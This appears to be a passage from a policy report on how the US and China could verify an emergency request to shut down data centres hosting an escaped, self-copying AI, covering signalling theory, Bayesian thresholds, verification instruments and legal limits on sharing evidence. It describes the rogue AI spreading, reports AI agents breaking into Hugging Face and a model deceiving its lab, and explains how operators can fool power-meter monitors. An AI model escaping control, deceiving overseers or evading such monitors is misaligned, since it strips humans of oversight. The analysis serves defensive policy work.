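The players noticed this gap and asked for a quick way to tell whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or on someone's instructions. In one session they also pointed out that a rogue AI might already have compromised the telephone and data networks, so even an honest request would need a separate, trusted line.

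Games in which players represent different countries show the rivalry more directly. In Intelligence Rising, typically four teams play AI companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". A player ready to bomb a data centre might also be willing to request its disconnection under a false pretext, although the developers do not report anyone trying this.

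The developers also found that companies tend to stress safety when talking to governments but often neglect it internally. This affects *p* too, because a government's warning is only as reliable as what the company has told it. Washington could pass on a company's false account in good faith, so Beijing would have to judge the honesty of both Washington and the company.

*Red Kraken*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, used an exercise to explore AI-driven cyberattacks on the United States. In its scenario, the attacks on ports and logistics were meant more to cause delay than permanent damage, while American leaders tried to work out whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or already attacking. A three-day disruption could matter if troops and munitions had to move in that time.

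A reversible request is therefore not necessarily safe. A recipient that disconnects a data centre for three days can reconnect it afterwards, but it loses the use of the data centre in the meantime. If the data centre handled military transport during a crisis over Taiwan, *C* would be large even though nothing had been damaged. The third request in the table has a low threshold because it is short and nothing important depends on the machine.

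None of these games was built around a rival's request for a shutdown. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024) has a similar setting, a US–China crisis over Taiwan, but its players, who came from government, the military, industry and academia, had to decide how to use a new AI tool of their own. RAND's Richard Girven counted 52 sessions of nine AI scenarios in about a year, so the robot insurgency games are a small part even of RAND's own series.

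Players in a two-hour game also know that nobody will suffer if they choose badly, so they may cooperate or threaten force more readily than real officials would. A better test would give one team a true or false request at random, have a second team play the sender, and vary how much the first team would lose by being tricked. If the formula is roughly right, players should demand more evidence as that loss grows.

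### Time, ministries and audiences

The formula treats *B* as fixed, but the benefit of disconnecting a self-copying AI shrinks as it spreads. Suppose *B* falls from 100 to 60 while Beijing's engineers spend four hours checking the list. The first threshold then rises from 0.40 to about 0.55. If Beijing started with a 0.20 probability that the request was genuine, it would now need evidence 4.8 times as likely under a genuine request as under a false one, up from 2.7 times.

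An investigation is therefore worthwhile only if it raises *p* faster than the delay raises the threshold. Officials would not know either rate. They might reasonably disconnect a few machines immediately and investigate the rest, but the formula leaves out this option because it allows only complying or refusing.

It also assumes that one person has all the numbers. In practice a cyber agency would think mostly about *B*, an intelligence service about *C*, and the ministry responsible for the data centres about *D*. If their thresholds for complying are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50 respectively, and each can block the decision, the government will comply only at 0.80 or above, and may refuse a request that two of the three would grant.

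Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that such fragmentation helps explain why US–China cooperation can fail even when the leaders want it. Unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step, it says, a leader's approval "produces a channel rather than a process". It describes the problem as particularly serious in the United States, where agency leadership can change every four years. The paper still treats distrust and strategic competition as fundamental, and bureaucracy as a lesser cause.

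Leaders may also consider political damage to themselves. A president who switched off hospitals or banks at a rival's request, then learned it was a trick, might lose office. If he refused a genuine request, he could blame the foreign laboratory for the damage. Adding 100 to *C* for the humiliation of being tricked would raise the first threshold from 0.40 to 0.64, even though the danger to the public would be unchanged.

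Public opinion could also push a leader towards complying. Players in two of the RAND sessions worried about panic and disagreed over whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. The Center for American Progress notes that nationwide chaos caused by a rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, which would make *B* very large for Xi. He might then disconnect the data centres quickly and call it a Chinese security operation, without mentioning Washington's request.

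## What would make a request believable

Washington could make its request more believable by sending what economists and political scientists call a costly signal, an act whose drawbacks an honest sender would accept but a deceiver probably would not. Washington could also give Beijing evidence to check for itself, but engineers have only begun to test most of the instruments that could show what is running inside a foreign data centre.

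### Why words carry little information

The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using the job market as his example. Employers cannot see how capable applicants are, and they learn nothing from an applicant's claim to be capable, because anyone can make it. But if capable people find it easier to finish a degree, employers can learn something about an applicant from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

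Jervis had made a similar distinction about governments in 1970. A liar can write a diplomatic note as easily as an honest official can, so the note is weak evidence. Observers have reason to give more weight to behaviour that is hard to fake. By Bayes' rule, if all honest senders and deceivers would send Beijing the same message, receiving it leaves Beijing's estimate at 0.20.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways for leaders to make a message costly. They can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their own hands, for instance with a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Washington would sink costs if it shut down American data centres before asking for Chinese help. Publicly naming the escaped model would tie the president's hands, because he would look foolish or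 dishonest if no model had escaped.

Fearon's examples are mostly about threats, while Washington would need to reassure Beijing. Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, studied how states that distrust each other can reassure each other. One of his main cases is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have been very reluctant to give up those troops and tanks.

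### Which costs deter a deceiver

Let *V*ₕ be what an honest sender gains if an act persuades the recipient, and *V*ₔ what a deceiver gains. If the act costs *c* for either of them, it separates the two when

*V*ₔ < *c* < *V*ₕ

Suppose Washington values help against a real rogue AI at 80 and a successful trick at 30. Any sacrifice it values between 30 and 80 would then make its request believable. But if the trick would cripple Chinese computing at the start of a war over Taiwan, it might be worth 200. No sacrifice could then prove the request honest, because any sacrifice large enough to deter a deceptive request would also deter an honest one.

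Patell and Guest (2026) ran into this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, so it would make any upfront sacrifice that the restrained state would make. They find more promise in penalties that fall only on a state that breaks its word.

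With costs like that, an honest sender must lose less than *V*ₕ from the act, and a deceiver must lose more than *V*ₔ. Suppose Washington agrees to a joint review of its records after the emergency. An honest Washington would lose 20 from the review. A dishonest one would have an 80 percent chance of exposure and would lose 300 if exposed, so its expected loss of 240 would deter even the trick worth 200. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and a government about to start a war might not care much about exposure either.

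Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds costs that a sender pays in instalments and costs that it can recover later. In his experiments, all four kinds could improve credibility when they were high, but recoverable costs could do so even when they were low. Washington could apply this finding by depositing compensation for Chinese data centres with a neutral bank, which would return the money if the review confirmed the escape. The two governments would have to set up the account beforehand. The finding also may not carry over to a real crisis, because people in an experiment have much less to lose than a Chinese minister would.

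Real signals separate the two kinds of sender imperfectly. Suppose 90 percent of honest senders and 10 percent of deceivers would take a certain act. If Beijing starts at 0.20 and sees Washington take it, the new estimate is

*p* = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 0.69

That is enough for the 0.40 Beijing would need in calm times, but not for the 0.775 it would need in a military crisis. The crisis would also weaken the signal. If a trick became so valuable that 30 percent of deceivers would perform the act, *p* would rise only to about 0.43.

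### Six acts compared

These percentages are invented, as rough judgements for the hypothetical case. Nobody has measured how often honest or dishonest governments would take any of the actions in the table below.

| Act | Cost if honest | Time needed | How a deceiver could fake it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut own affected data centres first | High | Minutes to hours | Sacrifice unimportant sites | Which sites and customers are involved |
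| Name the model and its developer | Moderate | Minutes | Use a company that plays along | Which laboratory has weak security |
| Hand over indicators to test | Low to moderate | Hours | Plant matching files beforehand | Part of what the sender knows |
| Ask only for reversible steps | Low | Minutes | Easily, but for little gain | Almost nothing |
| Admit observers | High | Hours to days | Show them a prepared site | Equipment, layout and customers |
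| Act simultaneously, in stages | Moderate to high | Hours | Cooperate until the stage that matters | When each side's machines will be off |

Beijing could partly confirm an American shutdown from abroad, because websites and services hosted at the affected data centres would stop responding. But it could not tell whether the machines had been turned off or only disconnected from the network, which a country preparing for war might also do. Washington would therefore be more convincing if it shut down centres it would badly want during a war, such as those serving military logistics, though it would also be more reluctant to do so.

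Publicly naming the developer would expose the story to scrutiny from people outside the government's control. Journalists would call the company, customers would demand explanations, and employees would know whether a model had really escaped. A private message to Beijing would avoid much of this scrutiny, so it would be less persuasive. But a public announcement could start a panic, so Washington might reasonably tell Beijing first and name the developer publicly a few hours later.

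Indicators persuade differently because the recipient can test them, even though they are easy to send. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls the relevant property fakeability, meaning how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it is supposed to show. The most useful indicator would be a fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Chinese engineers could compute the same kind of code for files on their own machines without telling Washington what they found.

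A match would show that a data centre held a copy of the model, but not who had put it there. The absence of a match would prove little, since a rogue AI could have encrypted or altered its files. But if Washington sent fingerprints instead of a list of data centres to disconnect, Beijing could search for the model and choose the targets itself. A deceiver who wanted to disable particular sites would then gain much less from a false request.

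Asking for reversible steps also makes deception less rewarding. A request to disconnect one data centre for an hour would hardly change Beijing's estimate, because a deceiver could make the same request. But asking for so little lowers *V*ₔ, so Beijing's starting estimate of 0.20 is already high enough for it to agree.

Observers could get to some American sites quickly, though they would see only what their hosts showed them. Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest groups of data centres, and staff from the Chinese embassy in Washington could drive there. They could confirm that a building was shut down, but judging whether a model had escaped would take engineers, who might need visas.

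Staged action would address Beijing's fear of disconnecting alone. Each government could cut off one site at an agreed minute, confirm that the others had done the same, then cut off three more and finally the rest. Kydd's work suggests that small steps like these can build trust if a hostile state would be unwilling to take them. But a deceiver might cooperate until the last and largest stage, and the rogue AI could keep spreading while the governments confirmed each stage. The early stages should therefore include the sites where the AI is most active.

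Washington would probably do best to open by sending the fingerprints, the developer's name and a request for a one-hour disconnection while already shutting down its own sites. Beijing should not count all of these as separate evidence, because one White House decision could produce both the announcement and the shutdown. A test on Chinese machines would be more independent. If a positive result were twice as likely under a genuine request as under a ruse, it would raise Beijing's estimate of the probability that the request is genuine from 0.69 to about 0.82, high enough to justify cooperating even in the military crisis.

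### What inspectors could check in hours

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to verify what a country does with its AI chips. Three are technical, using security features built into the chips, taps on the network cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think the human methods could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that determined states could probably get around the technical ones until engineers have made substantial progress.

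In an emergency, then, Beijing would mostly depend on people. Its officials could question the laboratory's staff by video, ask the electricity supplier for readings and send someone to look at the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often replace technology that does not exist yet. The argument is most convincing when the claim being checked is simple. For example, an inspector can see that somebody has cut the power to a hall of machines, and a meter can show that the power stays off.

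Showing that a data centre is running again without the rogue AI is much harder than showing that it has shut down. An inspector cannot tell one model from another by looking at the racks, and the operator may have thousands of customers. The two governments might therefore verify a shutdown within hours but take weeks to agree on when it was safe to end it.

### What power meters have shown so far

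Power meters appeal to inspectors because they can sit outside the machines, where the operator's software cannot alter the readings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip. He recorded the chip while it was idle and running a small model in permitted ways, then looked for anything that did not match those recordings. In the main test, he hid 188 episodes of training, the process that creates or modifies a model, among permitted work. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

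The operator could defeat the test by cheating during the initial recordings. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one disguised run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would need to supervise those recordings before a crisis, which they could not do on machines that a rogue AI had already rented. Kimpson also tested for hidden training, but an escaped model may only be running, which could look much like a customer's ordinary use.

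Measuring how much hidden work a chip does is harder than recognising what kind of work it is. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain why. The energy needed for one calculation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can run its declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on something else. The energy reading then leaves room for up to

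*H* = ((*r*₂ − *r*₁)*N* + *S*) / *r*₀

hidden calculations. Here *N* is the number of declared calculations, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the least and most energy that each could plausibly use, *S* is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and *r*₀ is the least energy a hidden calculation could use. With invented values of 100 declared calculations, energy costs of 1 and 1.4, no uncertainty about overheads and a hidden cost of 0.8, the operator has enough energy for 50 hidden ones. The chip must also have time to do them.

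On Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. This is a cautious upper limit, but they did hide at least 0.41 of capacity with a schedule designed to evade the power meter. When they gave the inspector much more access, including the ability to rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059 of capacity. If the same limit held for a data centre with 10,000 chips, its operator could still hide almost 600 chips' worth of work, and a copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips.

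Detection using whole-building power meters is at an earlier stage. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers looked for the regular pulse, about once a second, that large training runs produce as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Their method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, but the power data was simulated. The method also can't detect a model that is merely running, because that doesn't produce the pulse.

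### Technology that governments would need to install first

Network taps may be better suited to monitoring a rogue AI, because it has to use cables to spread. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose devices that compute a fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the data behind a fingerprint and check that nobody had altered it. The operator would not have to hand over all its traffic, and neither side would need to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but equipping every large data centre in two countries would take far longer.

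Checks built into chips could reveal the most, since the chip itself would record which programs it ran. These checks also require the most trust in the manufacturer, because Beijing would have to accept that an American company had not hidden a way to falsify the records. According to Baker and colleagues, governments might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

Engineers are running small trials of complete verification systems. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month trial on two servers with 16 chips in total. A government-funded institute will attack the system without showing the company its plan, and the results will be public even if they are bad. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes another pilot, which uses network taps and reruns recorded work to see whether the results match.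 Both companies want governments to adopt this technology, but Lucid Computing says its system is not ready for a treaty and cannot check computers that lack its equipment.

A rogue AI could rent ordinary machines that no agreement covers, which is a serious gap in the hypothetical case. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so a few copies running for a week would fall well below that scale. Verification could help show that the American laboratory's own data centres were off, but it would be less useful for finding every copy.

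Chinese officials might also distrust instruments that foreigners designed. In the workshop report *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya writes that mainland China has essentially no community working on verifying AI treaties. Chinese engineers would need to help build these instruments and test them by attacking them before Beijing would be likely to rely on them.

### Habits formed before a crisis

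States can prepare with less effort through confidence-building measures, which are routine practices, such as notification or observation, meant to lower the fear of surprise attack. In 1986, Western and Soviet-bloc governments agreed in Stockholm to admit inspectors within 36 hours of a request to check suspicious military activity. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following year. The inspectors could arrive that fast because negotiators had spent more than two years settling the rules.

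The OSCE, which includes the United States and Russia but not China, adopted 11 confidence-building measures for cyber security in 2013 and expanded the list to 16 in 2016. Under these measures, members can name contact points, consult one another about incidents that might cause tension and share information about threats. At the UN, where China also takes part, governments agreed on four global measures in 2023 and four more in 2024. The eight measures include a directory of contact points, joint exercises and exchanges about protecting critical infrastructure.

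Both sets are voluntary, and neither lets one country inspect another's computers. Governments have used them to run exercises and keep contact lists current, but there is no well-known case in which one of the three powers believed a rival's account of an attack because of either set. Few cyber notifications have gone through the American risk-reduction centre, which also suggests that officials seldom use such arrangements when an incident is serious.

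A state's failure to explain itself can be informative, as the OSCE's older military measures show. In February 2022 Ukraine formally asked Russia to account for its troops near the border. Russia had 48 hours to answer under the rules, but it let the deadline pass. The procedure did not prevent the invasion less than two weeks later, but Russia's silence gave other governments one more reason to expect it. If China asked about an American alert, Washington's silence could be informative in the same way, provided both governments had already agreed on a deadline for replying.

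In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren want a standing dialogue to include a joint review after each incident, which would make false alerts riskier for the sender. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh would keep disputes about responsibility out of the warning channel. This would make routine use easier, but Beijing would have to raise its doubts about a request elsewhere.

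A record of accurate alerts could make a request more believable. If it raised Beijing's starting estimate from 0.20 to 0.30, the act taken by 90 percent of honest senders and 10 percent of deceivers would bring *p* to about 0.79, just above the threshold for a military crisis. But a government could send true alerts for years and then use the trust it had earned to tell a single lie. Patell and Guest add that leaders and their intentions change, so Beijing could not assume that a new president would be as honest as the last.

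### When an honest state keeps its secrets

All of this assumes that an honest government would do what is necessary to be believed, but it might not. American intelligence agencies could refuse to explain how they found the machines in Guizhou, because doing so would end access that took years to obtain. The laboratory might refuse to let Chinese engineers near its most valuable model, and some disclosures might be illegal. The cost in the separating condition would then be higher than *V*ₕ, and honest senders would stay silent, as deceivers would.

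The objection is correct that a refusal does not prove deceit, and Beijing should allow for that. If 90 percent of honest senders would open their records and only 10 percent of deceivers would, a refusal should lower Beijing's estimate of the probability that the request is honest from 0.20 to about 0.03. But if the records are so sensitive that only 40 percent of honest senders and 5 percent of deceivers would open them, a refusal should lower it only to about 0.14. Beijing would learn more by asking for something an honest government could easily give.

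Governments sometimes give up secrets to be believed. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States played recordings of the Soviet pilots' radio traffic at the UN Security Council. Japan had intercepted the traffic, and playing it revealed to Moscow how well its neighbours could listen. But the two governments wanted to discredit the Soviet account and were not asking Moscow for anything. Washington might be less willing to give up such secrets just to reassure Beijing.

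Technology could reduce the sacrifice. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from several organisations. Each learned the result without seeing the others' data. A similar program could compare an American list of suspicious addresses with Chinese logs and report only the matches. But Harack warns that the chips' existing protections might not withstand an attack by a major power, and he expects a fuller system to take a few years to develop.

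Until then, American officials could keep the laboratory's information separate from U.S. intelligence. The escaped model's fingerprints would come from the laboratory's files and reveal almost nothing about how the model works. Officials could prepare them before any emergency and send them without explaining how they had found the machines in Guizhou.

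## What the law lets each side hand over

President Trump could lawfully send Beijing most of the evidence about an escaped model within hours, and Xi could do the same for Washington. The companies that hold much of the evidence have far less freedom. In both countries the strictest rules apply to firms that deal directly with a foreign government, and many of those rules stop mattering once officials take over the exchange.

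In the hypothetical case, Washington's evidence might consist of server logs containing personal data, an undisclosed software flaw that the model used to enter machines, technical details of the model, and classified intelligence about the machines in Guizhou. Washington would want logs from those machines in return.

### Server logs

An American cloud company would probably hold the American logs. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids it to give outsiders its customers' stored files and messages. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, the company may give them to a "governmental entity", but the Act defines that as an American federal, state or local body. However, the Act does not stop the company from giving a foreign government records of which addresses connected and when.

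The Justice Department's rule on bulk data, in force since April 2025, is a smaller obstacle to sharing logs than it looks. It restricts dealings that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data. The rule covers names linked to network addresses once a set includes more than 100,000 Americans, and a big provider's logs could easily pass that number. But it is aimed at commercial dealings, such as selling data or hiring a supplier, so handing over data for free in an emergency may fall outside it. It also exempts official US government business. A cautious company lawyer would therefore advise giving the logs to a federal agency and letting the agency decide what to send on.

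The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes that route safer. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), the Act gives companies privacy and liability protections when they share threat data with the government and each other. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act's definitions exclude foreign powers, so it would not protect a company that wrote directly to a Chinese ministry.

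The Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. It has already lapsed twice, during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 and again in early 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but that the Senate has not begun debating its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

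Sharing would still be legal after a lapse, but each company's lawyers would have to work out the risks themselves, perhaps during an emergency. Industry groups also warned Congress that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse where companies and agencies find and patch software flaws together. The Treasury negotiates with Beijing about AI incidents, so it would lose a source of information it might need for a warning.

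The logs in Guizhou fall under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021. Organisations and individuals in China may not give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies unless the competent authorities approve. This rule clearly covers the FBI and probably doesn't cover an American laboratory, but if a data-centre manager guessed wrong, the company could be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has the same rule for personal data. Neither article sets a deadline for approval.

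Article 36 restricts companies and individuals, but the state can still decide to help Washington. Under Article 35 of the same law, companies must cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security. Chinese officials could therefore collect the logs themselves and send them to Washington.

A Chinese company sending logs to an American company would face different rules. The Cyberspace Administration reviews many data exports, and a review can take 45 working days or longer. Since March 2024 it has exempted personal data that a company must send abroad in an emergency to protect people's lives, health or property. The exemption does not cover "important data", which Chinese regulators define as data that could endanger national security or the public if it leaked. Logs from a data centre that serves ministries could count as important data.

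### The undisclosed flaw

In most cases, American engineers could tell Chinese defenders about the flaw without an export licence. The US Commerce Department controls exports of some hacking technology, but its rules exempt information exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" with the people responsible for fixing the problem. China's national CERT fits that description. Because the exemption is for information, it would not normally cover a working program that exploits the flaw. Commerce also has a broader licence exception for cybersecurity products, but Chinese and Russian government agencies cannot use it.

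If an American intelligence agency had found the flaw and was using it to spy, an interagency board would decide whether to disclose it. Under a White House policy published in 2017, the board weighs the value of keeping such a flaw secret against the danger of leaving it unpatched. Agencies have five business days to respond to a proposal, which is far too slow here, but no law prevents the president from deciding the same evening.

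The board would have good reason to hesitate. Under Chinese rules from 2021, companies that supply network products in China must report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The ministry passes the reports to the national CERT and to a police-run centre. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso argued that the Ministry of State Security also gets access to the reports. If Washington told Beijing about a flaw before the maker had fixed it, Chinese hackers might use it against American companies.

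The same rules bar China's researchers from giving unpublished details of a flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. An engineer in Guizhou who discovered that the model got in through a flaw in Windows could report the details to Microsoft but not to the US government.

The ministry expects companies to report flaws to it as well as to the software's maker. In November 2021 Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. A Chinese company in the hypothetical case would probably conclude that it should tell Beijing before anyone else.

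### Details of the model

A fingerprint of the model's files is the easiest item to release, because it reveals so little that it is unlikely to need an export licence. The laboratory could send it to the US government, or publish it so that Beijing and Moscow get it at the same time. The Commerce Department generally does not control unclassified technology that anyone can freely read.

More detailed information belongs to the laboratory. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's trade secrets unless a law authorises it. The president cannot simply waive this prohibition, but the laboratory can consent to disclosure, and it would have a strong interest in helping stop its own model.

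In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created an export control on the files of the most powerful unpublished models, then announced in May that it would not enforce the control. Other controls still apply when the recipient is a foreign military or intelligence agency. Washington has little reason to send the rogue AI's files anyway, since Chinese engineers who found a copy in Guizhou would already have them.

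If the escaped model were Chinese, Beijing would have similar discretion. Its catalogue of restricted technologies includes some kinds of AI, and a company needs a licence to export them. Approval can take 30 working days, but the government could grant it much faster.

### Classified intelligence

American secrecy rules rest mostly on presidential orders, so a president can share almost any secret with almost anyone. In May 2017 Trump told Russia's foreign minister and ambassador in the Oval Office about an Islamic State plot to hide bombs in laptops. The intelligence reportedly came from Israel, which had not agreed to share it with Moscow. Critics called this reckless, but few argued that it was illegal. American agencies customarily ask an ally before passing on its intelligence, which could delay sharing by hours if the ally had spotted the machines in Guizhou.

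Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, lets the head of an agency disclose secrets to people without clearance when there is an imminent threat to life or when defending the homeland requires it. The agency head can do this even if the president is unavailable. The agency must reveal as little as possible to as few people as possible.

American intelligence agencies also have a "duty to warn" policy. If they learn that somebody plans to kill, kidnap or seriously injure people, they are supposed to warn the intended victims, even foreigners. Washington said it followed this policy in March 2024, when it told Russia that Islamic State might attack a large gathering in Moscow. American law did not delay that warning. Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow.

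China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, requires agencies to get state approval before giving secrets to foreigners. It also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. An official could classify almost any internal assessment of the Guizhou machines as one or the other, and would be safer refusing to share it than deciding alone to release it. Xi could settle the question quickly, since he leads both the Party's national security commission and its cyberspace commission.

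### Whom the Wolf Amendment binds

The Wolf Amendment is a condition that Congress has attached to annual spending laws since 2011. In its current form it binds NASA, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Space Council, though people sometimes describe it as a ban on American cooperation with China. These bodies may not spend money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically authorises it or they certify that the activity poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. They have to notify Congress 30 days beforehand.

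The State Department, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI can all talk to Beijing without breaching the amendment. It could still cause trouble because it covers the White House science office, which works on AI policy and whose experts might be useful on a call with Chinese engineers. In 2011 the office spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found the spending unlawful. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress could not constitutionally stop the office from conducting diplomacy for the president.

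Another law restricts the Pentagon more than the Wolf Amendment does. Since 2000 Congress has forbidden military exchanges that would expose sensitive American capabilities, including surveillance and nuclear operations, to the Chinese armed forces. The law exempts search and rescue and humanitarian operations, neither of which obviously covers responding to a rogue AI. This is another reason to send the evidence through civilians.

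### What a leader could waive within hours

| Limit | Whom it binds | Who can lift it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US classification rules | Officials | President, or agency head in an emergency | Minutes to hours |
| US export licences | Companies and individuals | Commerce Department | Up to 90 days normally, hours if the president insists |
| US bulk-data rule | Companies and individuals | Exempts official business | None |
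| Ban on sharing stored files and messages | Cloud companies | Congress, but US agencies can receive them in an emergency | Hours, through an agency |
| Trade Secrets Act | Federal officials | The company, by consenting | Hours |
| Wolf Amendment | Three agencies | Congress, or certification | At least 30 days for certification |
| China's Article 36 | Companies and individuals | Competent authorities | No deadline |
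| China's flaw-disclosure rules | Researchers and companies | Ministries that issued them | No deadline |
| China's secrecy law | Officials and others with access | Authorities, or in practice Xi | Hours if Xi decides |

The times in hours are estimates. The firmest limits are those Congress wrote, and Washington could get around each one by choosing a different sender or asking the owner's permission. China's limits are looser for the leadership but probably stricter for everyone else, because a junior official or a company risks punishment for acting before getting approval. If either leader said the law prevented him from sending anything, the other could reasonably take it as a refusal.

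### Moscow's rules and American sanctions

American companies would need more care with Russia. Its national centre for computer incidents is part of the FSB, which has been under American sanctions for hacking since 2016. A company could breach those sanctions by offering the centre technical help. Sanctions rules generally exempt official US government business, so a federal agency would again be the safer sender.

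Russian companies have to notify a regulator before they send personal data abroad. If the recipient is in a country the regulator considers inadequate, such as the United States, the company may have to wait ten working days, with an exception for protecting life and health. China is on the approved list, so Russian companies could send logs there sooner than to the United States. For critical infrastructure, the FSB controls exchanges with foreign bodies. As in China, a decision by the president would remove most of the delay.

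### What companies must tell their own governments

Any American warning depends on what laboratories report, but no general federal law requires them to report an escape. Three states have passed laws that begin to fill this gap. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, these laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes Chinese developers.

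| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large AI developers | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Between 2027 and 2028, depending on the duty |
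| US critical-infrastructure rule | Companies that suffer an attack | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Expected early 2027 |
| China's incident-reporting measures | Network operators | 1 to 4 hours | November 2025 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028, but the section on incidents in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no date of its own. The Act applies the 2028 date to published safety frameworks and audits, and requires developers to file ownership statements from January 2027.

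The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. California's law, in the copy published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts loss of control or the theft of a model's files as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word.

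In the hypothetical case nobody has been hurt, so the laboratory might not have to report anything. It would have to report only if the model had deceived the laboratory to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and had clearly made a catastrophe more likely. The laboratory's lawyers could spend days debating whether the model had done so. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen the law, including by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

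Even a prompt report might not reach the federal government. California and Illinois may pass reports on but do not have to, and officials must first consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. Neither state's law mentions foreign governments.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to use other powers to investigate OpenAI. He subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and on 16 November he sued it under the state's general unfair competition law. He called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", CBS News reports in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Subpoenas can reveal a great deal, but only after someone knows there is something to investigate. Trump has tried to block state AI safety laws, including through an executive order he signed in 2025.

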